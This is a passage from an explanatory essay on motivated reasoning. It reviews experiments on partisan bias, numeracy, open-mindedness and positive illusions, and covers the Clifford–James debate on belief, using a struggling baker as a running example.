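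A gap of 9 points is moderate. People would show roughly this gap if they treated the fact that a message was welcome as evidence that it was true, with a Bayes factor of 1.2, and the fact that it was unwelcome as equally strong evidence that it was false.

The bias also made people trust false messages more than true ones, by 6 points. People's first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited their party, so true messages often corrected them in a direction they didn't like. For example, a Republican who had guessed too high would get a message from True News that the figure was lower, or one from Fake News that it was even higher. People didn't trust false messages more on the neutral questions.

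Thaler checked several explanations that don't involve motives. Some people may not have understood what a median is, but the results were similar when their guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they had given. Others may have answered to support their party instead of answering honestly. If so, their first guess would already have reflected that support, and they would have had no reason to move further. But the half of participants who had a chance to guess again moved more readily towards their party's answer than away from it.

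The message may also have made people think about the question again, and so brought them closer to a partisan belief they had held all along. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, and they took about 15 seconds on each.

The experiment is good evidence that motives can distort judgement even when prior beliefs can't. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary disagreement comes from motives, because ordinary news does contain information, and people can reasonably interpret it using what they already know.

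### Good news that changes nothing

If people believe what makes them happy, they should trust cheerful messages about almost anything. Thaler (2022) tested this with the same method and more than 1,500 people in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*. The questions covered subjects such as infant mortality, global poverty and how many children survive a form of leukaemia. One answer to each was plainly better news than the other, but it didn't flatter the participants or help their side.

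People rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference well within what chance would produce. The result is precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics. In the same research, people trusted messages that favoured their party by an extra 5.3 points, and messages that said they had done better than expected on the quiz by an extra 8.5. (In related work, Thaler found the bias about one's own performance among men but not, on average, among women.)

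The average could have been zero because optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out. Thaler tested this by dividing people into those whose first guesses were optimistic and those whose first guesses were pessimistic, and found that neither group favoured one kind of news. In separate surveys, most people said that good news would make others happier, but they didn't expect it to distort their judgement as politics or pride would.

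Thaler concludes that wishes steer reasoning towards a belief only when the belief does more than please people, such as flatter them, guide their behaviour or help them persuade others. This is consistent with the experiment in which people misjudged striped patterns that threatened them with a shock, because they had a personal stake in the answer. The baker's case has the personal stake and the flattery that the leukaemia question lacked. A message that sales will be higher than expected would be good news for the baker's own savings and would also flatter the baker.

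### Judging research before and after seeing its results

People rarely receive news from a source known to be either always right or always wrong. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) instead used scientific research on political questions. Some participants evaluated the research without knowing its results, while others knew them. The first group's ratings show what people think of the methods when they have no reason to like or dislike the conclusion.

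This comparison can't isolate motives by itself. Before hearing any prediction, the baker gave the consultant a 50% chance of being an expert. A prediction of failure lowers that to 29%, and a prediction of survival would raise it to 62%. So even a baker with no motives would depart from the blind rating, and would lower it more for bad news than raise it for good news. If people rate scientific research in the same way, that doesn't prove they wanted a particular result.

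For this reason, Celniker and Ditto also measured people's prior beliefs in *Of preferences and priors*, which covers four studies with 4,010 participants. According to Herd, people rated research methods much lower when the results clashed with their politics and beliefs than when they didn't know the results. Their prior beliefs and preferences had separate effects, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

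The main weakness of these experiments is that prior beliefs are hard to measure. A person who says that gun laws probably reduce crime may also have beliefs about which researchers are honest and which methods work. If the questionnaire doesn't cover those beliefs, their influence will look like the influence of a preference.

### Identities handed out at random

Randomly assigning people an identity avoids the need to measure everything they believe. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, gave people an identity they hadn't had before. Participants took a personality test, and the researchers then told them that their personality matched a particular national character. The match was made up and assigned at random. Someone might be told, for example, that they belonged on "team France". The researchers found no differences between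 teams in what people had known beforehand.

Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants needed less convincing to accept information that suited their new identity than information that went against it. Herd describes the effects as small but highly significant. Large effects would be surprising, since people are unlikely to care much about a team they joined a few minutes ago. A lifelong loyalty might have a stronger effect, but these experiments can't show how much stronger.

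Beliefs could also explain the results of these experiments. Most people think well of themselves, so someone who learns that they resemble the French could infer that the French have some good qualities, and then find favourable claims about France more plausible. That belief would have formed during the experiment, and Oeberst and Imhoff's account of bias relies on this kind of belief about oneself and one's group. The experiments do rule out prior knowledge, the main explanation proposed by critics of the older research on Democrats and Republicans.

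Dawson, Gilovich and Regan's card puzzle gives some further support to the motivational view, because students were much better at testing a rule about early death when the rule implied that they themselves were at risk.

### Changing the order of the evidence

Bayes factors multiply to the same product in any order. Suppose the baker starts at even odds, then hears about the hotel's order, which has a factor of 2, and then the consultant's prediction, which has a factor of one third. The odds end at 2 to 3, as they would if the baker had heard the prediction first.

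Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, looked for motives in people's responses to real political arguments by comparing people who learned which party supported a proposal before reading the arguments with people who learned it afterwards. Those who learn it first can dismiss whatever would embarrass their own party, while those who learn it afterwards have already taken the arguments in. If loyalty affects how people read, the party's support should therefore make more difference when they learn about it first. If people merely have different prior beliefs, the order shouldn't matter.

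In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real proposals from American state ballots. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposal, so the researchers could show people supporters from either party without lying. They reproduced two patterns that others had taken as signs of bias. People rated an argument about 10 points higher out of 100 when it agreed with their earlier opinion, and learning that their party was in favour moved their support more than twice as much as reading a favourable argument did. But the party's support had no more effect when people learned of it before reading the arguments than when they learned of it afterwards.

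This is some of the best evidence for the view that prior beliefs explain most of the apparent bias. People who think their party usually supports good policies have reason to treat its endorsement as information about whether a policy is good, and the participants' behaviour was consistent with that.

In the second experiment, which left out the parties, people were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the relevant information, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. As in the motorcyclist's lawsuit, people who knew their side beforehand apparently took in the same information differently, and their opinions drifted towards that side as they read. Tests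 of what they remembered showed no clear difference.

Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than party loyalty. But Thaler's participants showed partisan bias without having to argue for anything. The topics may explain the difference, since crime under Obama probably stirs stronger feelings than an unfamiliar voting system. The baker has strong feelings and has also been arguing for more than a year.

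A test based on order also misses a motive that affects only a person's starting beliefs. If hope only raises the baker's starting odds, as in the comparison with the experienced stranger, the order of later evidence will make no difference. Little and Nunnari think almost no experiment could detect such a motive.

### Whether some personalities are more prone to it

If motives cause the bias, people with stronger motives should show more of it. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) worked out which personality traits should go with more bias under each explanation. If people defend cherished beliefs to feel better, those with low self-esteem should be more biased because they need comfort more. If they do it to protect their place in a group, those with a strong need to belong should be more biased. If prior beliefs are responsible, the bias should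 be greater among people who are overconfident or quick to form opinions, and smaller among those who readily admit they might be wrong.

The researchers measured 15 traits. In one study, Democrats and Republicans judged whether political statements were true, and in the other, people with favourable or unfavourable attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines judged statements about the vaccines. Some statements were true and some false, and some suited each side. The researchers measured myside bias by how much more readily a person accepted statements that suited their views, whether or not they were true. This differs from being bad at telling truth from falsehood, which makes people accept false statements and reject true ones on both sides.

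Myside bias helped explain why some people believed more false statements than others. But none of the traits tested, including self-esteem, the need to belong and willingness to admit error, was reliably related to myside bias across the two studies.

The failure counts against both sets of predictions, but it doesn't refute either explanation, because a personality trait is only a weak guide to what someone wants on a particular question or how firmly they believe something about it. A person can have high self-esteem and still be desperate for one bakery to survive. The result also fits Stanovich's observation that people who are very biased about one subject are often not biased about others. Whichever explanation is right, being generally secure and modest gives a baker no reason to assume that their forecast for the shop is sound.

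### How a small wish can tip a close judgement

Prior beliefs and motives can also work together, and even a weak motive may then have a large effect. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) compares two ways people handle rival explanations. Some weigh each explanation by how well it fits the evidence. Others adopt the one that fits best and then reason as though it were certain.

Suppose the baker has two explanations for a bad month. If the roadworks were to blame, the shop has an 80% chance of surviving, but if customers have lost interest, the chance is 20%. Given the evidence, lost interest is slightly more likely, at 52% to 48%. A baker who weighs both explanations by their probability puts the chance of survival at 49%, while one who assumes the more likely one is true puts it at 20%.

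If a faint hope reverses those figures, so that the roadworks seem 52% likely to be the cause, the first baker's estimate rises from 49% to 51%, and the second baker's rises from 20% to 80%. The second baker's estimate changes more because it relies only on the likelier explanation, which is now the roadworks. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* proposes an experiment to test this, in which unequal payments give people a reason to prefer one conclusion. It predicts that the payments will have more effect on people who adopt a single explanation than on people who weigh both, and that the effect will be greatest when the two explanations fit almost equally well.

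If that prediction is right, a person's motives may have very little effect when the accounts clearly point one way and a large effect when they don't. A baker would also benefit from keeping the second-best explanation in the calculation.

### Why the cause changes the remedy

Herd points out that the bias exists whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects how people should fight it. The main practical difference between the explanations is what additional evidence can do.

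Suppose the baker starts at 80%, and three consultants of the same kind as the first, each working independently, all predict failure. The odds of survival should fall from 4:1 to 4:27, or about 13%. The same update applies even if hope set the starting odds too high. An inflated starting point is the least harmful kind of motivated reasoning, since enough shared evidence will bring the hopeful baker's and the gloomy sibling's estimates together.

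If hope also leads the baker to disregard two of the three predictions, the odds fall only to 4 to 3, and the baker still gives the shop a 57% chance. More reports will then help much less, because the baker will find reasons to dismiss most of the unwelcome ones. The baker needs to handle evidence differently, for example by judging whether a consultant's methods are sound before learning the prediction. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) presents withholding the results as a way to reduce bias as well as detect it.

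In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny notes that few effective methods address the motivational part of the bias, partly because researchers don't yet know exactly how motives produce it.

The sibling faces the same choice when trying to change the baker's mind. If the baker expects the shop to survive because of something the sibling doesn't know, such as a second hotel about to place an order, accusing the baker of wishful thinking will start another quarrel and settle nothing. They would do better to tell each other what their estimates are based on. But if the baker has already seen the figures for rent and sales and found a separate excuse for each, the baker will probably find an excuse for the sibling's next spreadsheet too.

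## The view that some of these biases are worth keeping

Trying to remove a bias makes sense only if the person would be better off without it. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that people can be better off with beliefs that go beyond the evidence, because such beliefs help them succeed or make them better friends.

### Beliefs that help make themselves true

The English mathematician William Clifford took the strictest opposing view in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), arguing that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who suspects that an old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so the owner talks himself out of his doubts by remembering how many voyages it has survived. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, and he collects the insurance when it sinks with emigrant families on board. Clifford held him responsible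 for the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied to Clifford that people want both to gain truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James thought Clifford put avoiding error first because of an emotion, the fear of being fooled. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

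James let feelings settle a question only under strict conditions. The person must find both answers believable and be unable to avoid choosing between them. The choice must also be important and hard to reverse, and the evidence must be insufficient to settle it. In other cases, including nearly all of science, he agreed that people should wait for evidence.

His strongest examples are cases where a belief changes the facts. Someone who assumes that a new acquaintance likes them will be friendlier, and the acquaintance may come to like them as a result. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on each other, while each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before the others join in. The passengers would fight back if they all expected one another to do so.

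Suppose the bakery has a 70% chance of surviving if the baker is hopeful, because hopeful bakers work harder and are nicer to customers, and a 30% chance if the baker is despondent. Each forecast is accurate for a baker in that mood, so the baker can choose hope without giving up accuracy. Hope doesn't change things outside the baker's control, such as the rent. And a hopeful baker who feels certain of success is still wrong, because the shop has a 30% chance of failing.

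Clifford's best reply is that even if a single unfounded belief does no harm, each one makes a person readier to accept the next. Similarly, someone who steals a small sum becomes dishonest even if the victim never misses the money. A baker who gets into the habit of believing comforting things about the bread may start doing the same with the accounts. Clifford offered no measurements, and Stanovich observed that people who are very biased on one subject are often not biased on others, which gives some reason to doubt that the habit spreads so easily. But that observation comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show what happens to one person who indulges a bias for years.

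### Whether friends should think better of each other

The sibling's prediction may have hurt the baker partly because it seemed to show a lack of faith. The philosophers Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that being a good friend can require thinking better of someone than the evidence justifies. In Stroud's example, you hear that your friend Sam slept with someone, never returned their calls and knowingly broke their heart. A good friend would question this story more closely than a stranger would, and look harder for a kinder explanation. In Keller's example, Eric has heard a lot of bad poetry at a café where his friend Rebecca is about to read. Keller thinks Eric shouldn't expect her poems to be awful, and should listen in a way that makes him more likely to think them good.

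Neither philosopher wants friends to be blind to each other's faults, and Keller accepts that Eric may decide the poems are bad. *Epistemic Partialism* (Mason, 2023) sets out their reasons for wanting some bias. Friendship depends partly on esteem, which friends have to maintain as they learn more about each other. People also expect their friends to defend them in public, and it would be strange to do this while privately believing the worst. Finally, knowing that a friend believes in you is encouraging. Keller (2018), in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, adds that friendship exists partly to help people cope with not being fully virtuous, so a good friendship need not meet the highest standards of reasoning.

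In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, Kawall (2013) replies that friends can do most of this without bias. Someone who has known Sam for years has evidence about his character that a stranger lacks. Eric may notice a clever metaphor because he is listening for one, but the metaphor is really there. For the rest, Kawall thinks hope is enough. Eric can expect the poems to be poor, hope he is wrong and listen carefully. If they are poor, he will be disappointed, but he won't have made the mistake of believing they were good.

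A biased friend may also be less helpful. Someone who always finds an innocent explanation for a friend's drinking will be slow to notice that the friend needs help, and someone who overestimates a friend's talents may encourage a project that is bound to fail. Praise loses its value once people discover that their friend would have admired anything they did.

Keller's point about encouragement is the hardest to answer, because a friend's sincere confidence can be encouraging even when it is mistaken. But the sibling could expect the bakery to fail, hope it survives and still help behind the counter on Saturdays. The baker would probably find this more supportive than confidence from a friend who never came in.

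### Positive illusions

*Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) reviews research suggesting that most people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and expect their own future to be better than other people's. It argues that these illusions make people happier, kinder and more productive, whereas many psychologists had thought that good mental health required an accurate view of oneself. According to the paper, people who expect to succeed try harder and for longer, so they succeed more often, even at things with poor odds.

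Some of these beliefs may not have been illusions. Taylor and Brown considered it logically impossible for most people to be better than average, but this depends on the kind of average. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are better than average. Taylor and Brown also reported that depressed people usually judged their control over events more accurately. However, many of the tasks depended on chance, so anyone inclined to feel powerless would have given the right answer. The psychologists Colvin and Block attacked this part of the argument. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* that this part only documented how common the illusions were, and that their case for the benefits came later in the argument.

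The evidence for benefits was mostly correlational, so happiness might have caused the illusions. There was some experimental support. In one study, researchers improved people's moods by leading them to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure. The evidence on persistence was less reassuring for someone in the baker's position. Taylor and Brown admitted in a footnote that persistence can be harmful when a task is impossible, and that studies disagreed about whether people with high self-esteem were more likely to persist in such cases.

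Later research supports the claim about happiness. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) pooled 299 samples with 126,916 people. Those with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be happier and less depressed, regardless of sex, age or culture. Studies that followed people over time found that such views improved their later well-being.

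Strangers thought well of these people, but the advantage disappeared among long-time acquaintances. People who exaggerated their own competence or similar qualities seemed more capable but less warm to others.

Illusions about oneself are hard to measure. The best method compares people's opinions of themselves with an external measure, such as an intelligence test. Dufner and colleagues also included studies that only asked whether people rated themselves above their peers, which a talented person could do accurately. They looked at how happy people were and what others thought of them, rather than at the quality of their decisions. An inflated view of the bakery could make the baker happier for a year and then cost them their savings.

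### False beliefs that change nothing

As Kahan's example of the barber suggests, a false belief can serve someone better than a true one if it keeps them on good terms with the people around them and has almost no effect on anything else.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) presents a model based on this idea that a belief can be useful without being true. In the model, people weigh the benefits of a new belief against the mental effort of adopting it. That effort depends on how far their probabilities move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A baker whose estimate of the bakery's chance of survival falls from 80% to 20% expends about six times as much effort as one whose estimate falls to 57%. The model produces confirmation bias in computer simulations, but this doesn't establish that real people weigh beliefs this way. Even if they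 do, a large change of mind may still be worth the effort when someone's savings depend on it.

People may also overestimate the social harm of disagreeing with their group. Hyland and Albarracin cite research in which American partisans expected their own side to react much worse to their disagreement than it did, by about 0.87 standard deviations. And someone who wants to avoid a quarrel can often stay quiet without adopting the belief.

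People also can't always tell which beliefs will stay harmless. Clifford argued that people store up even trivial beliefs and act on them later. Suppose the baker's relatives all kept shops and agreed that customers will always pay more for quality. While the baker had a salary, sharing this belief was harmless and made family dinners pleasant. It became harmful when the baker had to price a loaf, and by then it seemed too obvious to check.

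### Keeping hope and forecast apart

One compromise is for the baker to work as if the shop will survive but budget using the real odds. Even Clifford allowed something similar. He thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities before they are entitled to a belief, partly because acting produces the evidence they need.

Hard work doesn't require optimism. Suppose the shop's survival is worth £60,000 to the baker, and opening an hour earlier would raise the chance of it by 10 percentage points. The extra hours are worth £6,000 whether they raise the chance from 30% to 40% or from 80% to 90%. But whether to borrow for a second oven depends on the overall chance. If the oven would earn £20,000 should the shop survive and lose £30,000 should it fail, it is worth buying only when the chance of survival is above 60%.

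Hope is hard to keep out of a budget when the same person has to hope and make the budget. Clifford thought that merely wishing for an answer was enough to stop someone from investigating it fairly, and Kunda's research on memory gives this some support. A baker who has spent all day picturing success may remember mainly the busy Saturdays when estimating next year's sales.

The compromise also becomes harder when confidence affects the outcome. Staff and lenders may respond to the baker's confidence, and people who sincerely believe in themselves tend to be more persuasive. In the earlier example, hope raised the chance of survival from 30% to 70%. If the baker can be hopeful enough while believing the chance is 70%, there is no conflict. But if the baker has to feel 95% sure to work that well, no accurate belief will produce the 70% chance, and the baker must give up either some accuracy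 or some chance of success. Even if the baker feels 95% sure, the budget should still use 70%.

It isn't clear how often people need this kind of overconfidence. The research that Taylor and Brown reviewed suggests that people work harder when they expect to succeed, but people can expect to succeed without overestimating their chances. Some people also work harder when they know they are in danger.

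### When self-doubt becomes a bias

A baker who learns about these biases may start to distrust every hopeful thought. Suppose the odds of survival are even at first. Two pieces of good news should each double them and two pieces of bad news should each halve them, leaving them even again. If the baker dismisses the good news as wishful thinking but accepts the bad news, the odds fall to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Although this feels careful, the baker is being as selective as an optimist.

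This mistake can be harder to discover than overconfidence. A baker who keeps a failing shop open will eventually run out of money, but one who closes a shop too early may never learn that it would have survived. Self-doubt doesn't necessarily make people more open-minded. In the studies that Hart and colleagues pooled, people who were less confident in their views more strongly preferred to read things that agreed with them.

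James recommended "a certain lightness of heart" about mistakes, since even careful people are bound to make some. He also thought that the best investigators badly want one side to be right but are equally nervous about being deceived, and that people who don't care about the result make poor investigators. The baker, for example, may notice that regulars have stopped buying rye bread long before an indifferent accountant would. James's argument gives the baker a reason to check unwelcome conclusions as carefully as welcome ones, though it doesn't show how often people become too doubtful.

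### When accuracy matters most

The baker can decide how much a bias matters by asking whether a decision depends on the belief, who will be harmed if it is wrong, and whether the mistake can be undone. James thought a choice mattered less if people could reverse it. Clifford's shipowner was so clearly in the wrong partly because his passengers bore the risk while he had insurance. Even some defenders of bias between friends set similar limits. For example, Warman (2019) argues in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* for giving friends the benefit of the doubt unless the stakes are too high or the evidence is beyond dispute.

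| The baker's belief | Decision that depends on it | Who pays if it is wrong | Can the baker undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My bread is the best in town" | None at present | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| "People will like the new loaf" | Baking a trial batch | The baker | Yes, by dropping the loaf |
| "Trade will pick up by spring" | Borrowing a parent's retirement savings | The baker and the parent | Probably not |

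The baker can safely enjoy the first belief and test the second cheaply. For the third, the baker needs to make the most accurate forecast possible, because the parent could lose money they don't have time to earn back.

The answers can change, so the baker has to ask again with each new decision. For example, believing the bread is the best in town stops being harmless if the baker uses that belief to justify raising prices. As James pointed out, leaving a question open is itself a decision with its own risks, though a hopeful baker will be tempted to say there is nothing to decide yet. Every month the baker puts off deciding whether to close costs the shop another month's rent.

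## Whether intelligence and harder thinking help

Thinking harder about a decision should help if the bias comes from hasty judgement. But people can also use thought to defend what they want to believe. A clever baker who wants to borrow a parent's retirement savings, for example, may spend a week on the decision and only find better excuses for doing so.

### Two views of what thinking does

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people fall for false political claims mostly because they don't stop to think. In research published in 2019, they gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a loaf and a bun cost £1.10 together, and the loaf costs £1 more than the bun, how much does the bun cost? The answer is 5p, but most people first think of 10p. People who did well on such puzzles were better at telling real news headlines from invented ones, even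 when the invented ones suited their politics.

Reflective people may also follow the news more closely and recognise more of the real headlines, so the result doesn't prove that thinking made the difference. Knowledge does seem to matter. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2022) reports that people's knowledge of basic science predicted their views on many issues more consistently than anything else measured.

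Kahan takes the opposite view. If people judge evidence partly to keep their place in a group, those who reason well are better equipped to do so. In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published evidence that fits this view. They asked students to rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and told them to set their feelings aside and be fair. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the thoughts they wrote down suggest that they spent most of the extra time rebutting them. The bias was strongest among those who knew the most about politics.

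Some of that extra scrutiny may have been reasonable, since well-informed students had more knowledge to check the arguments against. But a baker who spends an hour looking for flaws in the accountant's forecast and a minute enjoying a supplier's compliment has thought a lot without testing the hopeful view.

### The same numbers as a skin cream trial and a gun law study

The best-known evidence for Kahan's view comes from a problem about reading a table. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures for cities that do and don't have gun control:

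| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The table covers more cities with gun control than without, so people solving the problem need to work out the percentages and compare those. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the figures support gun control. People who only glance at the first two columns tend to notice that 223 is much bigger than 75 or 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime.

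Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave a problem of this kind to 1,111 American adults. Some read that the table came from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, while others read that the same numbers came from a trial of a skin rash cream. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, which reversed the correct answer. They used a nine-question test to measure numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully.

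Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75% of those with at least seven correct answers on the numeracy test solved it. In the gun version, only 57% of equally numerate people did, and numeracy helped mainly when people liked the correct answer. The table below uses predictions from the researchers' statistical model to compare people who got seven numeracy questions right with people of the same politics who got three right.

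| | Advantage when the correct answer was welcome | Advantage when it was unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

The most numerate people were the most divided. They were 45 percentage points more likely to solve the gun problem when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for the less numerate.

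Kahan and colleagues explain this as a form of motivated stopping. A quick look at the table suggests the wrong answer. People who like that answer accept it, however good they are with numbers. People who dislike it look again, but only those who are good with numbers can find the mistake.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because numerate people were no worse than others at reading tables when they disliked the correct answer. Their small advantages in the right-hand column could be due to chance. They were more divided only because they did better than others when they liked the correct answer. The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 also has a margin of error of 16 points either way.

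### What later tests found

Ballarini and Sloman repeated the experiment in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017). They found that people's politics affected how they read the data, but did not find that numeracy made this worse. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that one independent study, in Australia, had replicated the original finding, six had failed to, and three had produced mixed results. It counts *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, though other researchers cite it as a failed replication. One of the six failures, a Swedish study of refugees and crime, found the reverse, a smaller gap between the two sides among more numerate people.

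After early studies failed to find the effect, Kahan and Peters argued that it might appear only in large samples of typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

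People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when they liked its conclusion. But the same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by about 11 points whether or not they liked the conclusion. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. Kahan would predict the opposite, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

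Prior beliefs explained only some of the bias. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched what they already believed about the policy, and a separate 8 points more likely when it suited their political side. Stagnaro and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the idea that skill makes people more biased, but not against motivated reasoning itself.

Even that bias does not appear on every divisive subject. Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between how Democrats and Republicans interpreted them (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022).

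### Easier sums and less time

Comparing numerate people with less numerate ones doesn't show what happens when the same person thinks harder. A Swedish experiment with 1,211 people came closer to testing this by giving some of them only 45 seconds to read each table. The rushed group made more mistakes on politically charged tables than people with no time limit, but the gap between the two ideological camps stayed about the same, so thinking for longer apparently made people more accurate without making them less biased.

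Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tried making the problem easier. They showed 974 British people a table about either skin cream or whether towns that allowed more Muslim prayer rooms saw more support for extremism. People answered once, then saw the table again with written instructions for calculating the percentages. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the political bias fell only slightly.

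In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, the researchers put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias fell substantially. The explanation in the first experiment also contained the percentages, but people had to read through the calculations to use them. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many didn't bother, since there was no penalty for a mistake.

In the first experiment, highly numerate people solved the skin cream problem 89% of the time but the prayer room problem only 68% of the time. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both. So the highly numerate people had the skill to do better on the prayer room problem but did not always use it. As in Stagnaro and colleagues' research, though, they were no more biased towards their own side than anyone else.

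A baker with muddled accounts could use the same method. If takings rose from £9,000 in March to £10,000 in April while rent rose from £1,800 to £2,200, the baker could easily look only at the rise in takings. A column showing that rent rose from 20% to 22% of takings would make the bad news harder to miss, even for a baker who would rather not see it.

### Why clever people can be just as one-sided

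General intelligence doesn't protect people much either. In the 1980s David Perkins found that more intelligent people think of more arguments about a question, but that intelligence is much less related to how many arguments they think of for the other side. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak have since found little or no connection between intelligence and myside bias in various experiments.

In one of these studies, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The difference was just as large among the more intelligent students. Some students may have thought Germany's laws were not theirs to judge,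 but it is hard to see why that would affect more and less intelligent students equally.

Stanovich and West also looked at 15 subjects on which students' beliefs suited their own circumstances. Smokers, for instance, were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent students were no less biased on any of the 15. All of them were university students, so a study of people with a wider range of ability might find a connection. Intelligence does help people set their beliefs aside when they are explicitly told to, but the baker gets no such instruction before reading the accounts.

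### The puzzle about open-minded people

Open-mindedness ought to help more than intelligence, since it includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Psychologists measure "actively open-minded thinking" by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that scores on their version of the questionnaire correlated with performance on all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking. For 17 of them, the scores helped predict performance even after controlling for intelligence.

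But open-mindedness scores do not predict myside bias, the bias that open-minded thinking should most obviously prevent. Stanovich and Toplak call this "a very troubling finding". In one study, liberals and conservatives who scored high on open-mindedness were even further apart on climate change than those who scored low. A later study did not find a wider gap among high scorers, but it did not find a narrower one either.

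The questionnaire may be part of the explanation, because someone who reads that people should revise their opinions in response to new information can think of any opinion they like. The baker may sincerely agree while thinking about brands of flour, and then refuse to reconsider whether the shop can survive. Jonathan Baron, who developed the idea of actively open-minded thinking, also thinks people can hold this standard and follow it in most areas, but fail to follow it where they are strongly committed.

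Stanovich and Toplak suggest that questioning a conviction takes far more detachment than rejecting a tempting answer to a puzzle. People often sense that something is wrong with their first answer to a puzzle, but they may get no such warning when they judge evidence about a cherished belief. This would explain why general open-mindedness helps so little, but the studies they review don't establish that it does.

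### Measuring accuracy and lean separately

Judging claims accurately and favouring one's own side are different things, and a single score can't measure both. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, measured them separately using a method based on signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from other influences on a person's answers. They asked Germans whether 20 claims about climate, energy, migration and crime were true or false. The correct answer suited the political left for half the claims and the political right for the other half.

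Their two measures are:

accuracy = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

lean = z(share correct when the answer suits the right) − z(share correct when it suits the left)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28.

The same calculation applies to the bakery, with good and bad news in place of right and left. Suppose the baker and the accountant each judge ten true and ten false claims about the shop, and each accepts seven of the true ones and three of the false ones.

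| | Correct when the answer is good news | Correct when it is bad news | Accuracy | Lean towards good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Baker | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.05 | 1.28 |

They get the same number right, so an ordinary test score would not reveal that the baker leans towards good news.

Stolp and colleagues developed the measure with 446 people, then used it on another 1,359. In the larger group, the size of a person's lean had almost no correlation with education (0.01) and a weak negative one with accuracy (−0.09). People who knew more about politics leaned slightly more (0.15). Political values and party together explained nearly half of the variation in which way people leaned, with values mattering more.

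There are several reasons to be careful with these results. People's accuracy on one half of the claims barely predicted their accuracy on the other half (the correlation was 0.13), and a score that unreliable could hide a real connection with political lean. The researchers also kept only claims that people on the left and right tended to answer differently, so the test was bound to find a lean. And someone who mostly reads left-wing news will have seen more facts that suit the left, and could get a left-leaning score while judging every claim honestly. Stolp and colleagues say their design can't identify the cause.

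### What "thinking it through" can do

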